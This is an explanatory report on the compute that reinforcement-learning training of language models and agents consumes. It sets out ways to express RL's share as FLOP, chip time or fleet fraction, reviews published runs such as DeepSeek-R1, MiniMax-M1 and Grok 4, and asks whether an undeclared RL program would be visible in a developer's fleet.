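# How much compute reinforcement-learning training of AI agents uses, and whether an undeclared program would show in a frontier developer's fleet

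## What RL training consumes, and three ways to state its share

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method is older than large language models and was used to train the programs that mastered chess and Go (Patel and AJ, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Since late 2024, AI developers have applied it on a growing scale to language models, first to train them to reason through mathematics and programming problems, and then to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

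A developer that used RL to train agents without telling its regulator, auditor or treaty partner would still need chips, and an outsider's chance of noticing depends on how many chips it used, for how long, and how many the developer has in total. Public statements about RL's share of training are hard to compare because "RL is half of training" can refer to arithmetic, chip time or money, and the three shares can differ several-fold for the same run.

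### From a base model to an agent

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to complete tasks. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, which includes RL and fine-tuning on worked examples.

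RL needs tasks and a way to score them, whereas pretraining needs only text. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, divides an RL system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. To train an agent to repair software, the system picks a task, such as a bug in a code repository along with tests that a correct repair would pass. The generator, a group of chips running the current model, starts several attempts at the task, usually 8 or 16, called rollouts. In each rollout, the model writes some reasoning and a command, the environment (a sealed-off virtual computer) executes the command, and the model reads the output before writing its next command. This repeats until the model submits a repair or reaches a length limit. The environment then runs the tests and assigns a reward, the trainer updates the weights,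 and the generator receives the new weights for the next step.

The update depends on how each rollout's reward compares with the rest of its group. Under Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the most common method among open models, the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The trainer then makes the successful token sequences more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although the chips have already used compute to generate it.

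DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the settings of a real run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 after step 8,200. A program scored the answers using simple rules. It checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, or compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases. DeepSeek also penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which it replaced every 400 steps. This penalty takes extra compute because the reference copy has to process the answers too.

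DeepSeek's model wrote long answers to single questions, but an agent also reads a lot of text. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) profiled two models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on small interactive tasks and found that text the models read, rather than wrote, made up 77% and 86% of the tokens.

### Counting the operations

The standard unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. For a language model, the count depends mainly on the number of active parameters, N, and the number of tokens. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts towards N.

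Running a token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Learning from the token also requires a pass backwards through the model, which takes about 4N more. Pretraining therefore takes about 6N operations per token. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

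An RL token goes through the model more often than a pretraining token. Generating it takes 2N and training on it takes 6N. Many methods add another 2N for a pass that computes the probability of the finished rollout. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) counts this as a pass through the reference copy, for a total of 10N per token, or 8N for a method without a reference copy. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also reaches 10N, but its extra pass recomputes the model's own probabilities. A run that needs both kinds of pass uses 12N per token, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). For most purposes, 8N to 10N is a fair range.

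That range assumes the trainer uses every token the generator produces, but in agent training it often uses far fewer. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the trainer dropped every group whose rollouts all earned the same reward, and generation accounted for 89% of the operations. The formula implies that only about 4% of the tokens that went through the model reached the trainer, so most of the compute went to attempts that never changed the weights. The average was a little over 2N operations per token.

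Long texts raise the count instead. The 2N rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens, and attention takes more compute as the text grows. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that for DeepSeek's unusual design, attention roughly doubles the compute needed to generate a token once the context averages 4,000 tokens. Other designs reach that point at much longer contexts, around 50,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B. If a second language model does the scoring, its operations also add to the count.

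DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's RL run, makes a convenient example because its developer disclosed the inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 10N, each RL token for this model costs 370 billion operations, so RL would use as much compute as pretraining after 8.9 trillion tokens. At 8N it would take 11.1 trillion. With rollouts of 20,000 tokens each, that is 440 to 560 million rollouts, about a hundred times the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's published run. For a model of any size, at 8N to 10N per token, RL matches pretraining when its tokens reach 60–75% of the pretraining tokens. A developer that discarded rollouts at the rate in *Divergent Paths* would have to process about 40 trillion tokens for RL to match pretraining.

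### Why RL uses chips less fully

A count of operations gives the arithmetic done, but a developer pays for chips by the hour. Converting operations to chip-hours requires the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed training runs. Utilisation in RL is usually lower, mainly because a model generates text one token at a time.

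When a model reads, the chip can process thousands of tokens together, and each weight it fetches from memory serves all of them. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before it, so a rollout supplies only one token per pass. The chip must still load the full model weights for that pass, as Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIDE*, and its arithmetic units sit idle much of the time while it waits on memory. Running many rollouts side by side lets them share each load. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, a contributor estimated the batch size needed for Nvidia's H200 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but read only 4.8 trillion bytes a second. Keeping its arithmetic units busy takes a batch of at least 600 tokens, and nearer 1,000 in practice. In a mixture-of-experts model,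 each expert processes perhaps one token in 8 to one in 32, which raises the requirement to between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens at once. Every running rollout also occupies memory for its own context, so fewer rollouts can run together when they are longer.

Agent training recovers some of this lost utilisation because agents read so much text. *JigsawRL* (2026) describes utilisation that spikes while the model processes new text and falls while it generates its own.

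Slow rollouts also leave chips underused. In the tasks that Gao and colleagues profiled, three quarters of the rollouts finished within 30% of the rollout stage's total time. Jacob and colleagues recorded a database-query task in which 99% of rollouts finished within 36 seconds and the slowest took 157. If a system waits for every rollout before it updates the weights, most of its chips have little to do while the slowest rollouts finish. The rollout stage also took over 70% of the total time for Gao and colleagues, and 50–76% of each step in *TAILROLL* (2026). Jacob and colleagues found that idle chips and half-empty batches wasted 17–40% of all GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, busy or not). They measured this on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with at most eight chips, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier run, though the causes do.

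Tools also cause delays. A chip can sit idle while a test suite runs or a web page loads, and the virtual computers take time to start. Chen and colleagues recorded one rollout that took 7,500 seconds, and when they tried to run 960 rollouts at once, some virtual computers took an hour to start.

Developers reduce these losses by letting the trainer and the generator run at their own pace. The trainer updates the weights while rollouts are still in progress and passes the new weights to the generator partway through. Some rollouts therefore come partly from an outdated version of the model, which can make learning unstable, so engineers limit how stale a rollout may be. Chen and colleagues used this arrangement for coding agents and still saw long waits. In a run with GLM-5, an open model, the trainer waited 74% of the time, largely because the tasks were too easy. Every rollout passed on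 55% of the problems, so the model learned nothing from them. In a run with Qwen3-235B, another open model, the trainer waited 30% of the time and reached 10.5% utilisation, and the system discarded 60% of the rollouts it had started.

The 10.5% covers only the trainer's 64 chips, and the generator occupied another 192. If training takes 6N operations per token and generation 2N, and the discarded rollouts used anywhere from no compute to as much as the ones the trainer kept, then the 256 chips together achieved roughly 3.5–5% of their peak, or 2.5–3.5% if the 10.5% excludes the time the trainer spent waiting. The run used open-source software on a cluster that was small by frontier standards. A large developer with software tuned to its own models probably does better, but the gap from pretraining is wide enough that some of it should remain.

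### From operations to GPU-hours and money

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, convert operations into dollars with a formula that works for both kinds of training:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

For the H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 that DeepSeek used, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. In the main text, they assume a utilisation of 0.15–0.35 for pretraining and 0.05–0.20 for RL. The appendix, which describes the simulation behind their estimates, has the same range for pretraining but gives 0.01–0.10 for RL, as the 10th and 90th percentiles. They do not explain why the RL range in the appendix is lower, by a factor of two at the upper end and five at the lower end.

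DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800-hours of pretraining for DeepSeek-V3. At 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that implies a utilisation of 35%, at the top of the pretraining range. Epoch AI earlier put the same run at about 23%. Both figures are correct but assume different peak speeds, so a utilisation figure means little unless its source also states the peak. DeepSeek trained partly in an 8-bit number format, and the earlier calculation divides by the chip's peak speed in that format, which is about 50% higher in Epoch AI's figures.

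Suppose DeepSeek had then used another 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for RL. The work would take 4.6 million H800-hours at a utilisation of 0.20, 18.5 million at 0.05, and 92 million at 0.01, the lowest value in the appendix. At $2 per H800-hour, the same amount of computation would cost between $9 million and $185 million, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining.

It is hard to tell from outside which range is more reliable. The SemiAnalysis run with Qwen3-235B had a utilisation of 5% or less across the whole system, which is inside the appendix's range but at or below the bottom of the main text's. Such low values therefore do occur, at least on public software, although in early 2025 Epoch AI considered around 5% unrealistically low for DeepSeek's RL. Values near 1% would mean a badly matched system, which a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL would have a strong incentive to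 fix. A working range of 3% to 20% for a large run would cover both the measurements and the likely improvements, with most of the uncertainty at the lower end.

The same doubt affects conversions from GPU-hours to FLOP. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of its model Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* converted this to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, while noting that utilisation might differ for RL. At 5–20% utilisation, the total would be 0.25–1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The reported hours don't depend on this assumption, so they are more reliable than the FLOP figure.

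### Three shares

Statements about how much of a developer's compute goes to RL usually report one of three quantities, often without naming it.

The FLOP share is the number of arithmetic operations used in RL divided by the number used in pretraining. It is useful for comparing how models learn and for applying legal thresholds that count operations. It does not depend on how efficiently the chips ran.

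The chip-time share divides the GPU-hours of RL by the GPU-hours of pretraining. Because RL runs at lower utilisation, this share is almost always larger than the FLOP share. The money share is close to the chip-time share but not identical. Developers may use different chips for generating and for training, and most environments run on servers without AI chips, as Patel and AJ point out, so GPU-hours leave out part of an RL budget.

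The fleet share is the GPU-hours used for RL divided by all the GPU-hours available to the developer over some period. The fleet is every AI chip the developer uses, owned or rented. Because the fleet also serves customers and runs experiments, this share is usually far smaller than the other two. It is the one that matters for whether undeclared training would stand out.

A made-up developer shows how far the three can diverge. It pretrains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation and then spends half as much, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on RL. Its fleet averages 300,000 H100-equivalents over the year, meaning that its assorted chips have the total computing power of 300,000 Nvidia H100s, and so offers about 2.6 billion GPU-hours. Pretraining takes 94 million of them. The hours for RL depend on the utilisation:

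| Utilisation in RL | GPU-hours of RL | FLOP share | Chip-time share | Fleet share over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 million | 50% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 140 million | 50% | 150% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 281 million | 50% | 300% | 11% |
| 1% | 1.4 billion | 50% | 1,500% | 53% |

At 10% utilisation, the developer could truthfully report that RL was half the size of pretraining, that it cost one and a half times as much, or that it took about a twentieth of the fleet. At the appendix's lower bound, shown in the last row, a single RL stage would fill more than half the fleet for a year.

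"Share" is also ambiguous. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining, one writer will report its share as 100% of pretraining and another as 50% of the total.

The fleet share depends more than the other two on what counts as RL. Those two normally describe the final training run, which produces the released model. Trial runs, failed runs and tests of new tasks come first and also use chips. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including pretraining, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers, over one-year periods in 2024 and 2025. They caution that these are shares of spending, not FLOP, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. If the made-up developer used twice as many GPU-hours on RL experiments as on its final RL stage, its fleet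 share at 10% utilisation would rise from 5.3% to 16%, and the other two shares would not change.

The length of the period has an effect of similar size. If the developer had run the whole final RL stage within one quarter, the stage would have used 21% of the fleet's GPU-hours for that quarter, compared with 5.3% for the year.

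## September 2024 to June 2025: RL as a small addition to pretraining

Before the autumn of 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Over the next nine months, several developers published enough about similar training to show that it still used little compute, though OpenAI published only ratios, not totals.

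### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time and o1's likely predecessor, solved 12%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute.

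OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME against the compute used in RL, on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose smoothly across the whole range. OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars, so the top of the range could have been a hundred thousand dollars of compute or a hundred million. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and did not disclose the compute for that either.

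OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude" in training compute, in a passage about RL. The company had also used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and Python, so the RL was partly agent training. A chart in the launch video showed o3 with ten times the compute of o1, but the presenters did not explain the axis. Epoch AI inferred that it showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on the AIME, which would be very unlikely for a model with that little training in total.

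The tenfold ratio can be used to calculate o3's RL compute only if o1's is known. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, and o3's base model took a similar amount of compute to pretrain, then o3's RL used about 10% as much as its pretraining. If o1's RL used 10%, then o3's used about as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI did not say whether it was counting operations or chip time, or whether the figure included experiments. Part of the increase may have come from longer rollouts, since o3 reasons at greater length.

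Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending on RL was "small for all players". He added that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI, which quotes the passage, could not tell whether the small amounts described real models. It took "hundreds of millions" to mean more than 10²⁶ FLOP, scaling up from the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3. That estimate is probably too high for RL, because at $2 per chip-hour and 10% utilisation, $200 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H800 chips.

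### DeepSeek-R1's accounts

DeepSeek published GPU-hours and costs for both its base model, DeepSeek-V3, and the RL that followed. It trained two reasoning models from that base, the first of which, R1-Zero, used RL alone. For the second, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples prepared with R1-Zero's help, ran a stage of RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples, and finished with a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. The figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1*, which both assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

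| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1-Zero and R1, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

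The reasoning models therefore took 5.3% as many GPU-hours as the model they started from. DeepSeek reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and the same 512 for roughly 80 hours to train R1, which agrees with the GPU-hour figures. DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which could have supplied all 147,000 GPU-hours in three days.

The share was probably smaller when measured in operations rather than GPU-hours. At 3–20% utilisation, the 142,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 would come to 1.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.5–3% of V3's pretraining.

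R1-Zero's published settings provide a rough check on that range. If all 5.3 million answers had run to the length limit, the model would have generated 211 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, that is 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 22% of what the chips could have done at full speed in 101,000 chip-hours. Real answers were much shorter. DeepSeek describes reasoning of hundreds to thousands of tokens. If the average was between 5,000 and 10,000, utilisation was about 3–5%. Attention, which takes a lot of compute in DeepSeek's design, could double that.

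In early 2025, Ege Erdil, then writing for Epoch AI, gave a higher estimate for the cost of R1's RL, about $1 million. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* contrasts this with the tens of millions of dollars that leading developers often spent on pretraining. Erdil's estimate assumed about 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and came to roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. Epoch AI was still using it in May 2025, which suggests that DeepSeek added its cost table to the paper later. The dollar estimate was about 3.5 times the table's figure. The FLOP estimate was further off, since 142,000 H800-hours yield only 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP in the usual 16-bit format even with every chip running at its peak. Erdil knew the model's size and had a detailed description of the method, which is more than outsiders have for most frontier models.

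The $294,000 covers only the runs in the table. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but lists no hours for those trials. It also describes the settings of a separate RL run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without giving the hours. The table has no entries for failed runs, for the reward models that scored general answers, or for the six smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. It is unclear whether R1's 41,000 hours include fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, but this matters little because the examples average about 5,400 tokens, and two or three passes would take around 1,500 to 2,300 H800-hours at the efficiency of V3's pretraining.

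DeepSeek's V3 accounts also exclude earlier research and trial runs, so the 5.3% compares one set of final runs with another. It does not show how DeepSeek divided its chips between RL and everything else while developing the two models.

### Other published runs

In June 2025, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reported a full RL run that took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. The run used about 258,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as R1-Zero and R1 combined.

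MiniMax started from one of its earlier models, which has 45.9 billion active parameters, and pretrained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens before RL. The 6N rule gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this extra pretraining, or between 1.7 and 3.9 million H800-hours at 15–35% utilisation. RL therefore took about 7–16% as many H800-hours as the extra pretraining, and a smaller share once the original pretraining is included.

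Agent tasks were a minority of MiniMax's training tasks. The company used nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming-contest problems and 25,000 general questions. Only several thousand tasks required the model to repair real software. These repair tasks may have used more than their share of the compute, since their rollouts tend to be long, but MiniMax does not report compute by task type.

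MiniMax replaced most of the standard attention layers in its model with a kind that needs less computation, and calculated that writing 100,000 tokens takes about a quarter of the operations that DeepSeek-R1 would need. An outsider who applied DeepSeek's operations per token to MiniMax's long answers would therefore overestimate the total. The reported cost is for one run and presumably leaves out the experiments in which MiniMax compared RL algorithms on a smaller model, and the attempts in which a numerical mismatch between the generating and training software kept the reward from rising.

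Nvidia's RL run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 140,000 H100-hours, close to DeepSeek's total. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 72 problems, and a separate 70-billion-parameter model judged whether they were correct (*Llama-Nemotron*, 2025). Nvidia had derived its model from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had pretrained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The RL run used less than 1% as much compute as that pretraining.

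Microsoft used far less RL compute for Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters. The published settings were 90 steps, 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. From these and an assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, Epoch AI estimated that the RL training used about 460 million tokens and less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.01% of the compute for pretraining.

Despite these differences, Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1. Before RL, Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer that can copy a stronger model's reasoning in this way needs less RL to reach a given score, so the score is a poor guide to how much RL the developer did.

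*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the system that the French developer Mistral used for RL training. The training turned Mistral Medium 3 into a reasoning model and raised its AIME score from 27% to 74%. The paper gives the batch sizes, the length limits and the number of problems (38,000 in mathematics and 35,000 in programming). It does not give the number of chips, the duration, the cost or the total number of steps, and readers can't work out the compute without at least one of these.

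The paper is more useful for its details of work outside the main run. To find mathematics problems of suitable difficulty, Mistral had one model attempt each problem 16 times. It then trained a second model by RL solely to grade their difficulty again, with another 16 attempts at each. With about 500,000 problems, each pass produced about 8 million answers, more than R1-Zero produced in its whole training run. Each answer took less compute than one in a training run, because the models only generated text and did not learn from it. Mistral also describes at least half a dozen other RL runs, mostly on models with 3 or 24 billion parameters, to test batch sizes, reward rules and mixtures of tasks.

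### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

*How far can reasoning models scale*, the Epoch AI article that discusses several of these runs, estimated that RL compute could keep growing for about a year at the pace implied by o1 and o3. If it grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

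RL could grow so fast because it started so small. Suppose RL costs 1% as much as pretraining. A tenfold increase takes it to 10% and adds only 9% to the total cost. A second tenfold increase makes RL cost as much as pretraining and raises the total by a further 82%. A third would multiply the total by 5.5, which few developers could afford within a few months.

The date follows from three numbers. Epoch AI put the largest runs at more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, for illustration, placed the RL frontier near DeepSeek-R1, for which it was using the estimate of 6 × 10²³. Tenfold growth every four months is three orders of magnitude a year, and fourfold growth a year is about 0.6. The gap then closes in

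log₁₀(10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10²³)) ÷ (3.0 − 0.6) ≈ 0.9 years

Growth of tenfold every three months would shorten this to about 8 months, and every five months would lengthen it to 15.

The starting point was too high. With 1.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek's RL, the four-month rate gives 15 to 19 months, which moves the meeting point from spring to between August and December 2026. At this rate, a tenfold error in the starting point changes the date by only five months. The frontier in May 2025 was more likely o3, whose RL compute nobody outside OpenAI knew.

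The growth rate is a weaker assumption because it rests on a single pair of models. Epoch AI assumed the tenfold increase took four months, the time between the releases of o1 and o3. But OpenAI published o1's scores in September 2024, seven months before it released o3, and it announced o3 well before releasing it. The dates of the training runs are not public. If the tenfold increase took seven months, the original calculation gives two years instead of one.

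Epoch AI gave three other reasons to doubt that RL would keep growing as fast. Developers might run out of suitable problems, RL might not carry over well from mathematics and programming to less clear-cut work, and the experiments behind each run might cost far more than the run itself. But Epoch AI also said that better data and algorithms might keep models improving after compute growth slowed.

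In July 2025, xAI claimed to have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining in its model Grok 4. If so, RL matched pretraining sooner than the forecast implied. This may be partly because pretraining had grown less than the forecast's ceiling. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the very largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Matching pretraining took less RL compute in those models than it would have in a record-sized one.

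The prediction that growth would then slow is harder to check. In the same September article, Epoch AI cited an estimate of tenfold growth every four months and thought such rates could not last much more than another year. That limit was several months later than the one in its May forecast. The semiconductor analysts Patel and AJ had predicted in June 2025 that much more money would go into RL than the billions already available for pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote early that year, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that developers were still concentrating on RL compute and owed their major recent gains to it. This is consistent with continued growth into 2026, but testing the tenfold rate would require absolute totals for successive models from one developer, and none of these sources gives them.

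### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because expanding RL took little compute. OpenAI has not published either model's total.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training rises from 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost because pretraining has shrunk. These figures are hypothetical, not GPT-4.5's actual costs,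 and Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could still have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model so much RL that its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's explanation for why it did neither is that OpenAI lacked the time, the tested methods and probably the data. Each rollout takes more compute on a larger model, and so does each experiment needed to find settings that work. Suitable tasks also take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead in programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered. It expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once the company had learned to use RL productively at that scale.

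All of this concerns the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. An outsider who followed only the final runs would have seen OpenAI's training compute fall while its spending on research compute rose.

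## July to December 2025: the first claim of parity and the first measurements of returns

When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it became the first developer to claim that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Earlier disclosures had put RL at a few percent of pretraining compute, or had only compared one model's RL compute with the next model's. In the following months, researchers published the first careful measurements of how much extra RL compute improves models, which affects how much more of it developers will want to use.

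### The Grok 4 launch chart

xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The claim that RL compute equaled pretraining compute comes from a bar chart in the launch broadcast, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Taken literally, the chart showed Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining compute as Grok 3 and an equal amount of RL compute on top. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *xAI's Grok 4* (2025), pointed out that the vertical axis had no labels and warned against treating the plot as precise.

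xAI never published a total for either stage in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. It also did not disclose how long the RL run lasted, how many rollouts it used, or whether the bars included experiments.

xAI gave several versions of how much RL had grown. Its slide showed Grok 4 with ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, and The Information reported the same ratio. In the broadcast, transcribed in the podcast episode *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a presenter claimed ten times more RL compute than any other model, although OpenAI had published no total for o3 to compare against. Musk said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If the slide is right, total compute can't have grown that much from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Taking pretraining as 1 for both models, Grok 3 would have used 1.1 in total and Grok 4 would have used 2, about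 1.8 times as much.

xAI also reported making its training six times more compute-efficient. If the gain came from keeping chips busier, ten times the operations would have needed only 1.7 times the chip-hours. If xAI counted the gain as extra compute, the number of operations grew less than tenfold. The announcement does not explain which applies.

The claim is physically possible. Grok 3 probably trained on about 100,000 H100s, and three months on that many chips is about 220 million GPU-hours. The enlarged Colossus could supply another 220 million in 46 days, and xAI had almost five months between the two releases. Epoch AI scaled up from what was known about Grok 3 and estimated that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but cautioned that xAI's statements were "often vague". If half of those hours went to RL, the RL run took 123 million GPU-hours,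 or 26 days of the whole cluster. So even if the slide is accurate, estimates of the RL run's chip time differ by almost a factor of two.

### Why equal chip time may mean a fifth of the operations

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, argued soon after the launch that parity almost certainly meant equal chip time, and that RL may have used only about a fifth as many operations as pretraining. He based this on xAI's prices, which were $3 per million tokens that Grok 4 read and $15 per million that it wrote. Reading uses a chip in much the same way as pretraining, while writing resembles generating rollouts. Since a provider pays for chip time, the fivefold price difference may mean that chips perform a fifth as many operations per hour when writing.

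Nesov assumed that pretraining took three months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the same chip time for RL would add about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 3.6 × 10²⁶ instead of 6 × 10²⁶.

Prices are loose evidence for utilisation. Several providers use the same 1:5 ratio for quite different models, perhaps as much from commercial convention as because of cost. The ratio also covers only token generation, whereas RL includes a learning stage that uses chips more like pretraining does. Generation accounts for 2N of the 8N to 10N operations per RL token. If generation is five times slower per operation and the rest runs at pretraining speed, each RL token takes as much chip time as 16N to 18N operations of pretraining. With equal chip time, RL would then perform half as many operations as pretraining, or slightly more.

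That calculation assumes the trainer uses every rollout. If it discards most of them, the ratio falls towards a fifth, and it falls further if chips sit idle during slow rollouts or tool calls. If RL runs at 3–20% utilisation and pretraining at 40%, RL performs 8–50% as many operations as pretraining in the same chip time. Nesov's estimate of a fifth is a reasonable central one.

Even with Epoch AI's lower estimate of the chip time and 3% utilisation, Grok 4's RL run would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times the upper estimate for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero together. This assumes that xAI ran RL for roughly as long as the slide implied.

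### How performance rises with RL compute

Developers have long used scaling laws, formulas fitted to small runs, to predict the results of large pretraining runs. RL had no established equivalent when Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* in October 2025. The study, done largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. By peak speed, that is about a million H100-hours, or roughly seven times what DeepSeek reported for R1 and R1-Zero.

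Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

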